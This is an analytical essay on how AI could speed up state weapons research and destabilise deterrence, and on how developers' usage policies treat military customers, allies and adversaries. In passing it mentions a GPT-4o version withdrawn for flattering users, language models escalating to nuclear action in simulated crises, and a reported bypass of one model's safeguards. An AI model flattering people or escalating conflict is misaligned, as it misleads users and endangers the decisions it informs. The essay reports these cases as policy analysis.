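Generous and colleagues compare defence planning to keeping two clocks in step. One marks how fast a country develops its defences, and the other how fast science gives possible enemies new options. They expect AI to speed up the science clock and leave the defence clock far behind. The first Columbia-class submarine has been under construction since 2020, and the class is due to serve until late in this century. Even a modest change to an existing nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

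The undersea sensing scenario that Pruet and colleagues published in February 2026 puts numbers on the problem. From 2030, sensing advances *k* times as fast as before, so the science available in year *y* is what planners would have expected in the year

2030 + *k* × (*y* − 2030).

In the scenario's tenfold speed-up, science reaches the level planners expected for 2130 by the start of 2040. By the middle of that year, around when the last Columbia-class submarine first deploys, sensing would have reached the level expected for 2135. If that submarine retires in 2085, sensing would already be 50 years ahead of what planners expected at the end of its service.

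A much smaller speed-up would still matter. If *k* is 2, the level of sensing expected in 2085 arrives in about 2057, when the last boat still has more than 27 years to serve.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of ten is an assumption, and a "year of progress" is not a physical quantity. Even a century of research at the old pace might not make submarines easy to detect, because the signals they give off may be too faint. Pruet and colleagues' most concrete example is a superconducting sensor, which is exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Better superconductors would make such sensors practical at sea, but the rival would still have to build and deploy them, with the usual delays.

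The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he points out that the attacker could never rehearse the operation realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

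Having several types of delivery system protects a nuclear force better than numbers alone. Suppose a sensing breakthrough left the whole submarine fleet with a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the state also had a bomber force and a mobile missile force, each with an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the three survived would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 77.5 per cent.

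Generous and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate by constantly developing new ones, including options it designed in the past but chose not to deploy. They also admit that this could start a destabilising arms race, because a rival that saw a stream of new nuclear delivery systems might not believe they were only for retaliation.

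### Attacking before power is lost

A state has a *preventive-war incentive* when it has reason to attack now because it expects to be weaker later. The standard account comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He wanted to explain why two well-informed states would fight when both could avoid the losses of war by making a deal.

In his model, the states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, which can be thought of as a year. Next year's prize is worth *d* times as much as this year's, so the whole future stream is worth 1/(1 − *d*). The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*. Next year this chance falls once, by *L*, and stays there. War costs the declining state *c*, and the winner keeps the prize for good. Attacking now is therefore worth

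*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

To keep the peace this year, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, 1. From next year it will concede only enough to make war not worth fighting, so the declining state can expect no more than the value of a war fought then. The best possible peace is worth

1 + *d* × [(*p* − *L*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

The declining state attacks if war now is worth more than this peace, which simplifies to

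*p* + *dL*/(1 − *d*) > 1 + (1 − *d*)*c*.

This is algebraically the same as Fearon's condition, which he wrote in terms of the rising state's chances. Take *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, so that war costs as much as one year's prize. Attacking now is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the best peace is worth 5.5 − 9*L*. Attacking is therefore better when *L* is above about 0.056, so an expected fall in the chance of winning from 60 to 54 per cent would be enough to cause a war.

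The declining state in this model fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack, and the rival cannot commit itself to being generous. This result does not depend on the rising state's intentions, which counts against the belief that a lead held by one's own allies would be stabilising.

Speed matters because the condition applies to each year separately. Suppose the declining state will eventually lose 20 percentage points, in equal yearly steps. The table shows how much of the prize the rising state would have to concede in the first year to prevent an attack.

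| Time over which the 20 points are lost | Loss per year | Share of the prize needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 points | 68% |
| 5 years | 4 points | 86% |
| 4 years | 5 points | 95% |
| 3 years | 6.7 points | 110% |
| 1 year | 20 points | 230% |

The rising state cannot concede more than 100 per cent of what is in dispute, so peace fails when the shift in power takes three years or less. If AI shortened a rival's rearmament from ten years to three, it could create a reason for war even if the final balance of power were the same.

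The cut-off depends heavily on which state makes the offers. Powell (2006) showed that Fearon's result is a case of a general rule: bargaining can fail when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by not fighting. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings. With the numbers above, and a war cost of 1 for the rising state too, the cut-off rises from about 0.056 to 0.26. The 20-point loss would then not cause war even if it all came in one year. Faster change is more dangerous in both versions, but 0.056 is not a usable estimate for real states.

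A high enough cost of war can remove the reason to attack. If *c* is 5, attacking is worth only 6 − 5 = 1. The rising state can match that by conceding one year's prize, so the declining state has no reason to attack, however large a loss it expects, provided that peace is never worth less than zero. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of five years of almost anything states argue about. The model therefore fits conventional wars and limited strikes better than a war between states with secure second-strike forces. A state might still attack if it expects to lose its second-strike force, because peace without that force might be worth less than zero.

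New weapons can also increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose a state would win 60 per cent of the time if it attacked and 45 per cent if it waited to be attacked. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement is stable if that 15-point gap exceeds the two sides' combined war costs, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. Powell traced this to the same mechanism, since a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that this extreme case occurs in practice, because even the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons that supposedly favoured attack.

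### Gradual and abrupt change

Pruet and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a country that is permanently behind in AI, which can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with the resources spent on it, attacking is worse for that country than waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, it has a stronger reason to attack. A belief that there will be time to respond can itself be stabilising.

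They also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas. This description probably fits weapons research best. Google DeepMind's overall progress in 2026 looks gradual, yet in September OpenAI's Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Similarly, missile guidance software might improve in weeks while submarines take decades to replace.

An abrupt change in power is less likely when a state fields new missiles slowly, because its rival's chance of winning would fall gradually as the missiles left the factory. A software update for thousands of missiles already in service could lower that chance just as much in far less time.

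Preventive motives seem to have been common in history but seldom enough to cause a war alone. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". AI might make such shifts more common, but their rarity so far is a good reason to start from a low estimate of the risk. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war. But the post is about the run-up to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), and a faster missile programme would shift power much less.

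Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discussed RAND research on the risk that believing AI will become powerful could make a preventive attack more likely. He asked whether, given that risk, AI experts should explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, since they will hear about AI anyway, often from people with something to sell.

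### Research with less warning

Weapons programmes usually give rivals some clues, such as specialists who stop publishing, new government buildings and prototype flights. Pruet and colleagues note that the need for human scientists has provided "a measure of transparency useful for stability". They ask whether AI will make important discoveries in a data centre that outsiders can barely observe.

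Even before AI, some discoveries were easy to hide. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before academics described it. AI could make such secrets more common in code-breaking, or in software that picks a submarine's signal out of noise. These secrets could also last less time, because a rival's AI might find the same idea independently. A long-range missile would still be harder to hide, because it has to fly thousands of miles in view of satellites and ships.

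The loss of warning can be substantial even for a missile. Suppose a new missile takes four years to design and three to test and build, and a rival learns of it halfway through the design. The rival has five years' warning, so if it needs four years to develop a countermeasure, it finishes a year before the missile is ready. Now suppose AI reduces the design work to a few months in a data centre, and the rival learns of the missile only when testing starts. It then has three years' warning and finishes the countermeasure a year after the missile is ready.

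Secrecy also makes mistaken attacks more likely. In Fearon's model, a state weighs a possible loss by its probability. With the same numbers as before, a state would attack if it thought there was more than a one-in-nine chance that a rival's breakthrough would reduce its chance of winning from 60 to 10 per cent next year. At that threshold, there might be no breakthrough in eight cases out of nine. Under Powell's assumption about who makes the offers, the state would attack only if it thought the breakthrough was at least slightly more likely than not.

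Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, considers this uncertainty the main danger. She argues that a faster race towards human-level AI could be safer than a slower one if governments could follow each other's progress. They could do this without revealing their models, by monitoring published test results, computing power in use and data centres' energy consumption.

Sharing this kind of information would reduce some false alarms, but it would reveal little about weapons research. A data centre used to design missiles may use no more electricity than one used to answer customers' emails. States also have good reasons to hide their military strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russian leaders' mistake,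 because they would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining Japan's plans would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

Arms control has a related problem. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was illegal. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable physical measurement exists for what an AI system might do.

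Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors who saw enough to check a treaty would also learn economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would work better for AI inside weapons than for AI that designs them, because a government could declare one military data centre and secretly design missiles in a civilian one.

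Treaties could still limit the finished weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can detect test flights, no matter how engineers designed the missiles. Such limits would make it harder to turn a secret design into a large force before rivals noticed, though they would not stop the research.

### When defences speed up too

AI would be less destabilising if it helped both sides equally, but it would still favour the side that depends more on design and less on factories. In the missile example, suppose the rival's four-year countermeasure takes two years to design and two to build. If AI also makes the rival's design work ten times faster, the countermeasure is ready in 2.2 years, well within the three years' warning. If the countermeasure instead takes one year to design and three to build, the same speed-up cuts the total only to 3.1 years, about five weeks too late.

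A navy cannot replace its submarines in time to counter a sensor made mostly of software. It could, however, use AI to design decoys, noise-makers and less predictable patrol routes, some of which would also be quick to put into use.

General claims about whether AI favours attackers warrant caution. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) regard the technology itself as mostly neutral in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They think attackers often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Their conclusion does not carry over directly to armies, because they study harm to society from things like disinformation and hacking, and because an invading army also needs a great deal of coordination.

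*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, as a precedent. Despite heavy spending, the programme never produced an impermeable shield. That failure probably helped deterrence, because a perfect shield would have let the United States attack without fearing retaliation. Faster work on defences is therefore alarming if they could stop a retaliatory strike, but reassuring if they protect the forces that would carry one out.

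*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends using AI in conventional war to support large numbers of weapons, deception, decisions by junior commanders and resistance to cyberattack. Most of these could serve either an attacker or a defender. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to deliberately favour defence by restricting broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers and using AI to strengthen defences. This is easier for hacking tools than for missile engineering, where the same guidance software can steer an interceptor or an attacking missile.

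### Less time for safety tests

A government that thinks its rival will soon overtake it may deploy equipment before it finishes testing. The best evidence for this comes from commercial AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the Kreps collection, wrote in 2025 that outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But avoidable faults were still reaching users, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people excessively.

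Similar haste could be much more dangerous in military AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action, though peaceful choices were more common. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders racing to build superintelligence might tolerate a chance of more than 10 per cent of losing control of it. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

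Weapons programmes took shortcuts long before AI. The US Army declared its first Dark Eagle battery fully fielded before the Pentagon's testers could judge whether the missile was effective. AI might make this worse by producing new designs faster than test ranges can test them. But it could also shorten the analysis after each test, leaving time for more tests. Nuclear weapons seem less likely to be rushed for now, because their software still has to pass a slow certification process.

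Brundage proposes baseline safety standards that governments and companies can verify worldwide, so that nobody gains by skipping tests. This seems realistic for commercial models, which outsiders can examine. But a weapons laboratory would be far less willing to let a rival's inspectors check how thoroughly it had tested a missile.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act against a rival's AI before it can produce new weapons. They regard superintelligence as a way to speed up every kind of military innovation, and they argue that no major power would let a rival have sole control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain that control, and the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

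The sabotage would escalate in steps:

- spying on the rival's AI developers;
- secretly degrading the training of a new model;
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons;
- striking those sites with missiles;
- threatening targets unrelated to AI.

To limit escalation, they want states to make the steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, since a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States in March 2026, but that is weak evidence that a state would attack a data centre in peacetime to stop a research project.

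Fearon's model offers some support for the idea. In the earlier table, a 20-point shift in power leads to war if it takes one year but not if it takes four. Sabotage that caused a three-year delay could therefore remove the reason for war, if it spread the shift over four years rather than just postponing it. The sabotage would also have to stay limited, and the victim would have to accept it without retaliating.

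Deterrence by sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence gives states a reason to wait, because retaliation follows only after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to be willing to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about what a rival's project will soon achieve. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its own models, and a foreign intelligence service would probably find it even harder to judge how close a project was to a dangerous level.

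*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written in response, rejects reliance on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Another difficulty, Mueller writes, is that an attacker who expects its sabotage to stay secret has little reason to fear punishment. Generous and colleagues ask how a state would interpret an attack on its AI infrastructure, and whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets in wartime. Without agreed answers, a government could mistake an attack meant as a limited warning for the start of a war.

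Sabotage is also poorly suited to stopping faster weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotaging a project to train a superintelligence, which needs an enormous data centre. A missile laboratory can get useful help from existing models, including open ones such as Kimi K3, running on much smaller computers. Sabotaging the next training run would not disable those models.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing to survive a rival's progress instead of trying to restrict it, including by making AI systems more resilient and developing counters to fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. A government can do much of this without knowing how fast a rival's laboratories are working. For instance, a navy could start testing decoys and varying its patrol routes now, before anyone knows whether a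 better submarine sensor is possible.

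## Allies and adversaries in developer policies

A navy designing decoys for its submarines and a rival trying to find those submarines may ask an AI model nearly identical questions about underwater sound. Developers mostly decide between such requests based on who is asking. Their usage policies generally ban the public from designing weapons, but several companies make exceptions for governments they trust and refuse to serve countries they consider adversaries.

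### How general bans acquired exceptions

Developers began setting different rules for different users fairly recently. Until 2024, the best-known restrictions applied to everyone, including the US armed forces. Four American developers then relaxed theirs within 13 months.

OpenAI was the first developer to change its policy on military use. On 10 January 2024 it removed a ban on using its models for "military and warfare". The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that revision only as clearer and more specific to each service. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, the company wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure. Sumability also says OpenAI removed a ban on weapons development, but the new policy still prohibited users from developing or using weapons.

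Anthropic followed in June 2024 with exceptions, described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as early warning of military activity. The company kept its other restrictions for these agencies, including the one on designing or using weapons, so a government missile laboratory, like any other user, was still not allowed to design missiles with Claude.

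Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, banned military uses and weapon development. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The contractors it named included Lockheed Martin, a lead contractor for Dark Eagle. Meta later extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to several European and Asian allies.

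Google's change to its weapons policy attracted the most attention. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google let that contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC. Google dropped the promise on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) identified the missing passage, titled "AI applications we will not pursue". According to Fortune (2025), when a reporter asked about the change, Google pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), a separate set of rules for the public, bans dangerous or illegal activities.

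The Chinese developer DeepSeek also dropped a ban on military use, but neither its old licence nor its new one distinguished between China's allies and adversaries. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited all military use. A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for.

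| Developer | Rule for ordinary users | Who can get an exception | Countries barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons (November 2026) | Certain government customers | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, plus companies they control (September 2025) |
| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones (November 2026) | Partners that OpenAI approves case by case | China and others |
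| Google | No dangerous or illegal activities (December 2024); the pledge against weapons ended in February 2025 | No published list | Gemini is unavailable in mainland China |
| Meta, for Llama | No military use or weapon development | US agencies and contractors (November 2024), later other allies | None in practice, because copies of the models circulate freely |
| DeepSeek | No military use of V3 (December 2024); no such limit on R1 (January 2025) | None needed for R1 | None in the licences |

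### What the current rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their public bans more detailed and their government exceptions broader. The ban in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers nearly everything the 500 missile engineers do, from design and testing to writing software for targeting and fire control. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, dates this version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic restricts activities rather than whole industries, so an arms manufacturer could still use Claude for its payroll.

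A clause in Anthropic's policy lets the company agree to different terms with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. In 2024 Anthropic explicitly kept the ban on weapons design for such customers, but the current clause contains no such limit. The clause mentions governments but not their suppliers, so it is unclear whether an engineer at one of the private companies that manufacture Dark Eagle could work under an exception granted to the Army. Meta's announcement was clearer because it named contractors.

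OpenAI's ban on weapons development explicitly includes conventional weapons, and *Usage policies* (2025) contains the same wording. Under the version of the policies in force since 20 November 2026, any national security work needs the company's review and approval. Each exception applies only to a particular partner, use and set of conditions.

In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI said it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but that an alliance is "not enough on its own". It also considers human rights, the strength of the law and whether anyone outside the agency can oversee the work. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law, but this list does not include designing weapons faster. The company also declines to separate offensive from defensive uses, because the same capability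 can be either depending on its purpose and context.

OpenAI has publicly named some of the governments it prefers to work with. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and a broader relationship with Britain. These arrangements concern protecting computers, so they do not permit any of these countries to use its models to design missiles.

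Anthropic does not offer its services in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). In September 2025 the company extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are controlled by a barred country, including those more than 50 per cent owned by companies based there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary abroad could end up building tools for the Chinese military.

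A company's ownership share doesn't always show whether it controls another company. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a German robotics firm. The Chinese company's indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, yet it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. Anthropic's wording about control probably covers this case, but Anthropic has to trace the ownership to enforce it. The ban also depends on detecting users who hide where they are, and Anthropic's own cases from 2026 show that people in China and Russia did weapons work with Claude before Anthropic stopped them.

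### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused two uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

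Amodei had different reasons for the two refusals. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, whether or not current law allowed it. He objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and the necessary oversight does not exist, but he thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. The second refusal could therefore lapse as models improve. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. An ordinary customer who did the same research with Claude would break the usage policy.

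Neither refusal concerned faster weapons development, so the most public dispute so far between an AI developer and a military did not involve the work of the 500 engineers. Amodei listed modelling and simulation among the military's existing uses of Claude, and said with some pride that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models at the national laboratories. He did not say whether anyone there used them to design weapons.

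To force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. President Trump then ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. Even so, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA by June to work on offensive cyber operations.

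### The case for helping democracies

Amodei opens his statement by arguing that it is existentially important for the United States and other democracies to defend themselves with AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) had described a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority and would share AI's other benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept that offer than to keep competing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he added the limit that democracies should avoid any use of AI that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose.

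OpenAI similarly warns that the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law if democracies go without advanced AI while authoritarian states develop or obtain it. It also thinks that elected governments, not a few private companies, should decide how to use AI for defence. An earlier OpenAI document on partnerships with other countries was more openly national, aiming to extend America's technological lead and build an international coalition around US-built "democratic AI". Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that replaced the company's old pledge, likewise argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

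These companies' arguments deserve some suspicion because they sell AI to the governments they want to help, but their claim that rivals will use AI anyway is well supported. Chinese laboratories can download capable models made in China, and Anthropic expects even models well short of the frontier to have military uses. If every American developer refused to help, it would slow American laboratories without stopping Chinese ones. Amodei can also point out that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

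The claim that a lead would deter war is weaker. A government can deter an attack with weapons its rival knows about, but a lead in design tools is mostly invisible until the weapons appear. The rival may still notice enough to be alarmed long before then. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state's intentions make no difference, so its democratic institutions would not remove the danger.

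### How the policy looks from Beijing

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* accepts that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, but objects to Anthropic combining this claim with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincingly a company shows that its models have dangerous military uses, the stronger the case for keeping those models from China. Chinese leaders then have more reason to treat American AI companies as part of a national security project, and to bring their own companies closer to the state.

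One reply is that Chinese leaders would be suspicious anyway. Their planners have to prepare for what American laboratories could do, whatever a company's usage policy allows this year. The Pentagon's threat to override Anthropic's safeguards by law gives them a good reason to ignore such policies. If a company's refusals would not reassure China, its exceptions may not alarm China much more. This reply is fairly persuasive for a single exception, but less so for a public campaign to preserve the American lead, which shows Chinese leaders directly that the advantage is the goal.

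OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a more constructive reply, in which the United States would use its lead to set up an international AI body modelled on the agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, potentially with China as a member. The two governments could use it to discuss model tests and crises. It would not solve Fearon's problem, because China would still have to trust the United States to share or limit an advantage it was free to keep.

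### Copies and delays

A rule about who may use a model works only while the developer controls it. The developer loses that control if a state steals the weights, and gives it up by publishing them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off their copy. Meta made its announcement about American agencies a few days later.

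Even a closed model provides only a temporary lead if a similar open one follows. Suppose a design project takes *T* months without AI, and a model makes the work *s* times faster. A developer bars a rival laboratory from using it, but an equally good open model appears *m* months later, before the rival has finished. The rival then needs

*m* + (*T* − *m*)/*s*

months, compared with *T*/*s* if it had been able to use the model from the start. The ban has delayed it by

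*m* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If a project would take 24 months without AI, and a rival must wait six months for an open model that doubles its speed, the rival finishes in 15 months instead of the 12 it would need with immediate access. If the model makes the work ten times faster, the delay grows from three months to 5.4. However good the model is, the delay can't exceed the six months before the open model arrives.

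A proponent of the ban could reasonably answer that 5.4 months is a long time when the project takes 2.4. The rival would need more than three times as long as a laboratory with immediate access. Each new generation of closed models could also renew the lead, as long as the open ones stay behind. The six-month wait is an assumption, though it falls within the range of four to seven months that the British institute found for cyber abilities. The wait could differ for missile engineering, and a lead of a few months in design could easily disappear if a test range isn't available when the prototype is ready.

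### When a trusted government changes

The government that receives an exception may not be the one that uses the weapon. Elections can bring in leaders with different aims, and a government can weaken the courts and legislatures that made it seem trustworthy. It can also sell its weapons to countries the developer would never have approved.

OpenAI says it can narrow, suspend or end a partnership. It also writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract, which permits "all lawful purposes", refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law should not loosen these limits.

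These protections work better for surveillance than for weapons research. If OpenAI cut off an agency that was using its models to monitor citizens, the agency would lose the tool it needed to continue, whereas a missile laboratory would keep any design it had already finished. The missile might then stay in service for 30 years and come under the control of leaders not yet elected.

Defenders of the exceptions can point out that no defence supplier, including a maker of wind tunnels or engineering software, has control over future governments, and that democracies have long accepted this risk in exchange for being able to defend themselves. The comparison is fair for a single missile but less reassuring for a general-purpose model, because one exception could speed up dozens of weapons projects before the next election.

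### Who counts as an ally

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Goldstein describes the stated national security concerns as undefined. According to the Cairo Review, the government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5. The order made no exception for allies, so it treated British and Chinese engineers the same. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

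These policies look different depending on the reader's country. A British reader might conclude that Britain needs its own model. India is a democracy that buys weapons from Russia and is not among the cyber partners OpenAI named. Anthropic's announcement of its sales restrictions includes China among the "adversarial nations". OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty. It writes that its duty is to all of humanity but gives the United States a "distinctive role" as its home jurisdiction, and it admits that some important American allies do not fit a framework based on democracy.

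OpenAI can reply that every company has to obey some country's laws, and that it judges governments by their institutions as well as their alliances. People in any country can ask whether a government is subject to independent courts, so this is a better standard than alliance alone. But an American company still decides which governments meet it, under pressure from the American government, which is also its customer.

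Chinese developers are in a similar position, even when their licences look neutral. The Cairo Review describes how the Chinese government can steer companies without taking them over, through registration rules, public purchasing and access to computing power. A Chinese military laboratory therefore does not need an explicit exception in DeepSeek's policies to use its models.

Anthropic has suggested another way to separate allies from adversaries, though only for protecting model weights from theft. Under its industry-wide recommendations, participants in a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats. Trust would depend on accepting shared rules that others could check, so a rival could in principle qualify. No such regime exists yet, and weapons laboratories would be especially hard to include.

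### One interceptor under three policies

Suppose a model cuts the time needed to design an air-defence missile from two years to one. A developer could decide who may use this ability based on the user, the model's capability or the likely effect on stability between armed states.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently have something close to a user-based policy. Under such a policy, a developer could agree to help the US Army's laboratory with a missile but refuse to help a Chinese laboratory, or a start-up with no government customer, with the same missile.

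Under a policy based on capability, the developer would first assess the model. If the developer had set its threshold at a doubling of design speed, this model would cross it and need strong safeguards before release to anyone, whatever the engineers' nationality. Nationality could matter afterwards, because one common safeguard is to limit a dangerous ability to trusted users, as OpenAI already does with its most capable cyber tools.

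A policy based on stability would ask what the missile protects and what a rival would lose. Air defence sounds harmless, but it can support an attack. In 1973 Egypt used surface-to-air missiles to shield its troops from Israeli aircraft as they crossed the Suez Canal. The more serious danger arises if the new missile can also stop long-range nuclear warheads. Suppose a rival expects to have 20 warheads left after a surprise attack, and each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it is aimed at. Ten interceptors, each aimed at a different warhead, would let 15 through on average. With 60, the defender could aim three at each warhead, and the average number getting through would be

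20 × 0.5³ = 2.5.

The rival's threat to retaliate would then be much weaker.

| Who wants the missile, and for what | Policy based on the user | Policy based on capability | Policy based on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory, to protect airfields from aircraft | Allow, with approval | Safeguards first | Probably allow |
| US laboratory, to stop most of a rival's surviving warheads | Allow, with approval | Safeguards first | Refuse |
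| Chinese laboratory, to protect its mobile nuclear missiles from aircraft | Refuse | Safeguards first | Possibly allow |
| Start-up with no government customer | Refuse | Safeguards first | Depends on the eventual buyer |

American developers are unlikely to accept the stability policy because it can favour an adversary over an ally. Protecting a Chinese retaliatory force might make both countries safer in a crisis, but the same missiles could also deter intervention if China attacked Taiwan. Anthropic's weapons-development threshold comes closest to this policy in its general description, which refers to international security and the global balance of power. But Anthropic uses the threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, not which government may design which missile.

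A developer would also struggle to apply the stability policy. An engineer who asks for help with guidance software may not know whether the government will buy 10 interceptors or 60. The interceptor's eventual abilities are also uncertain. In a November 2020 test, the US Navy destroyed an intercontinental-range target with the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor developed to stop shorter-range missiles.

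Governments have tried to solve this problem with measurable limits. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on a way to separate permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from the nationwide defences that a 1972 treaty banned. The criteria included whether the interceptor flew faster than three kilometres per second and how fast the targets used in trials flew. The agreement never took effect, but a developer could similarly refuse to help anyone with interceptors above a certain speed. Engineers state such figures in their specifications, so a developer could check them more easily than a government's intentions. The limit would still not reveal how many interceptors a government planned to buy.

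## Whether state military research should count as a dangerous capability

A developer that refused to help with fast interceptors would still need to know how much its model speeds up that work. Adding state military research to a frontier safety framework could commit the developer to measuring and reporting this speedup. It could also commit the developer to a capability threshold. Most of the objections below apply more strongly to the threshold than to the measurement.

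### The case for inclusion

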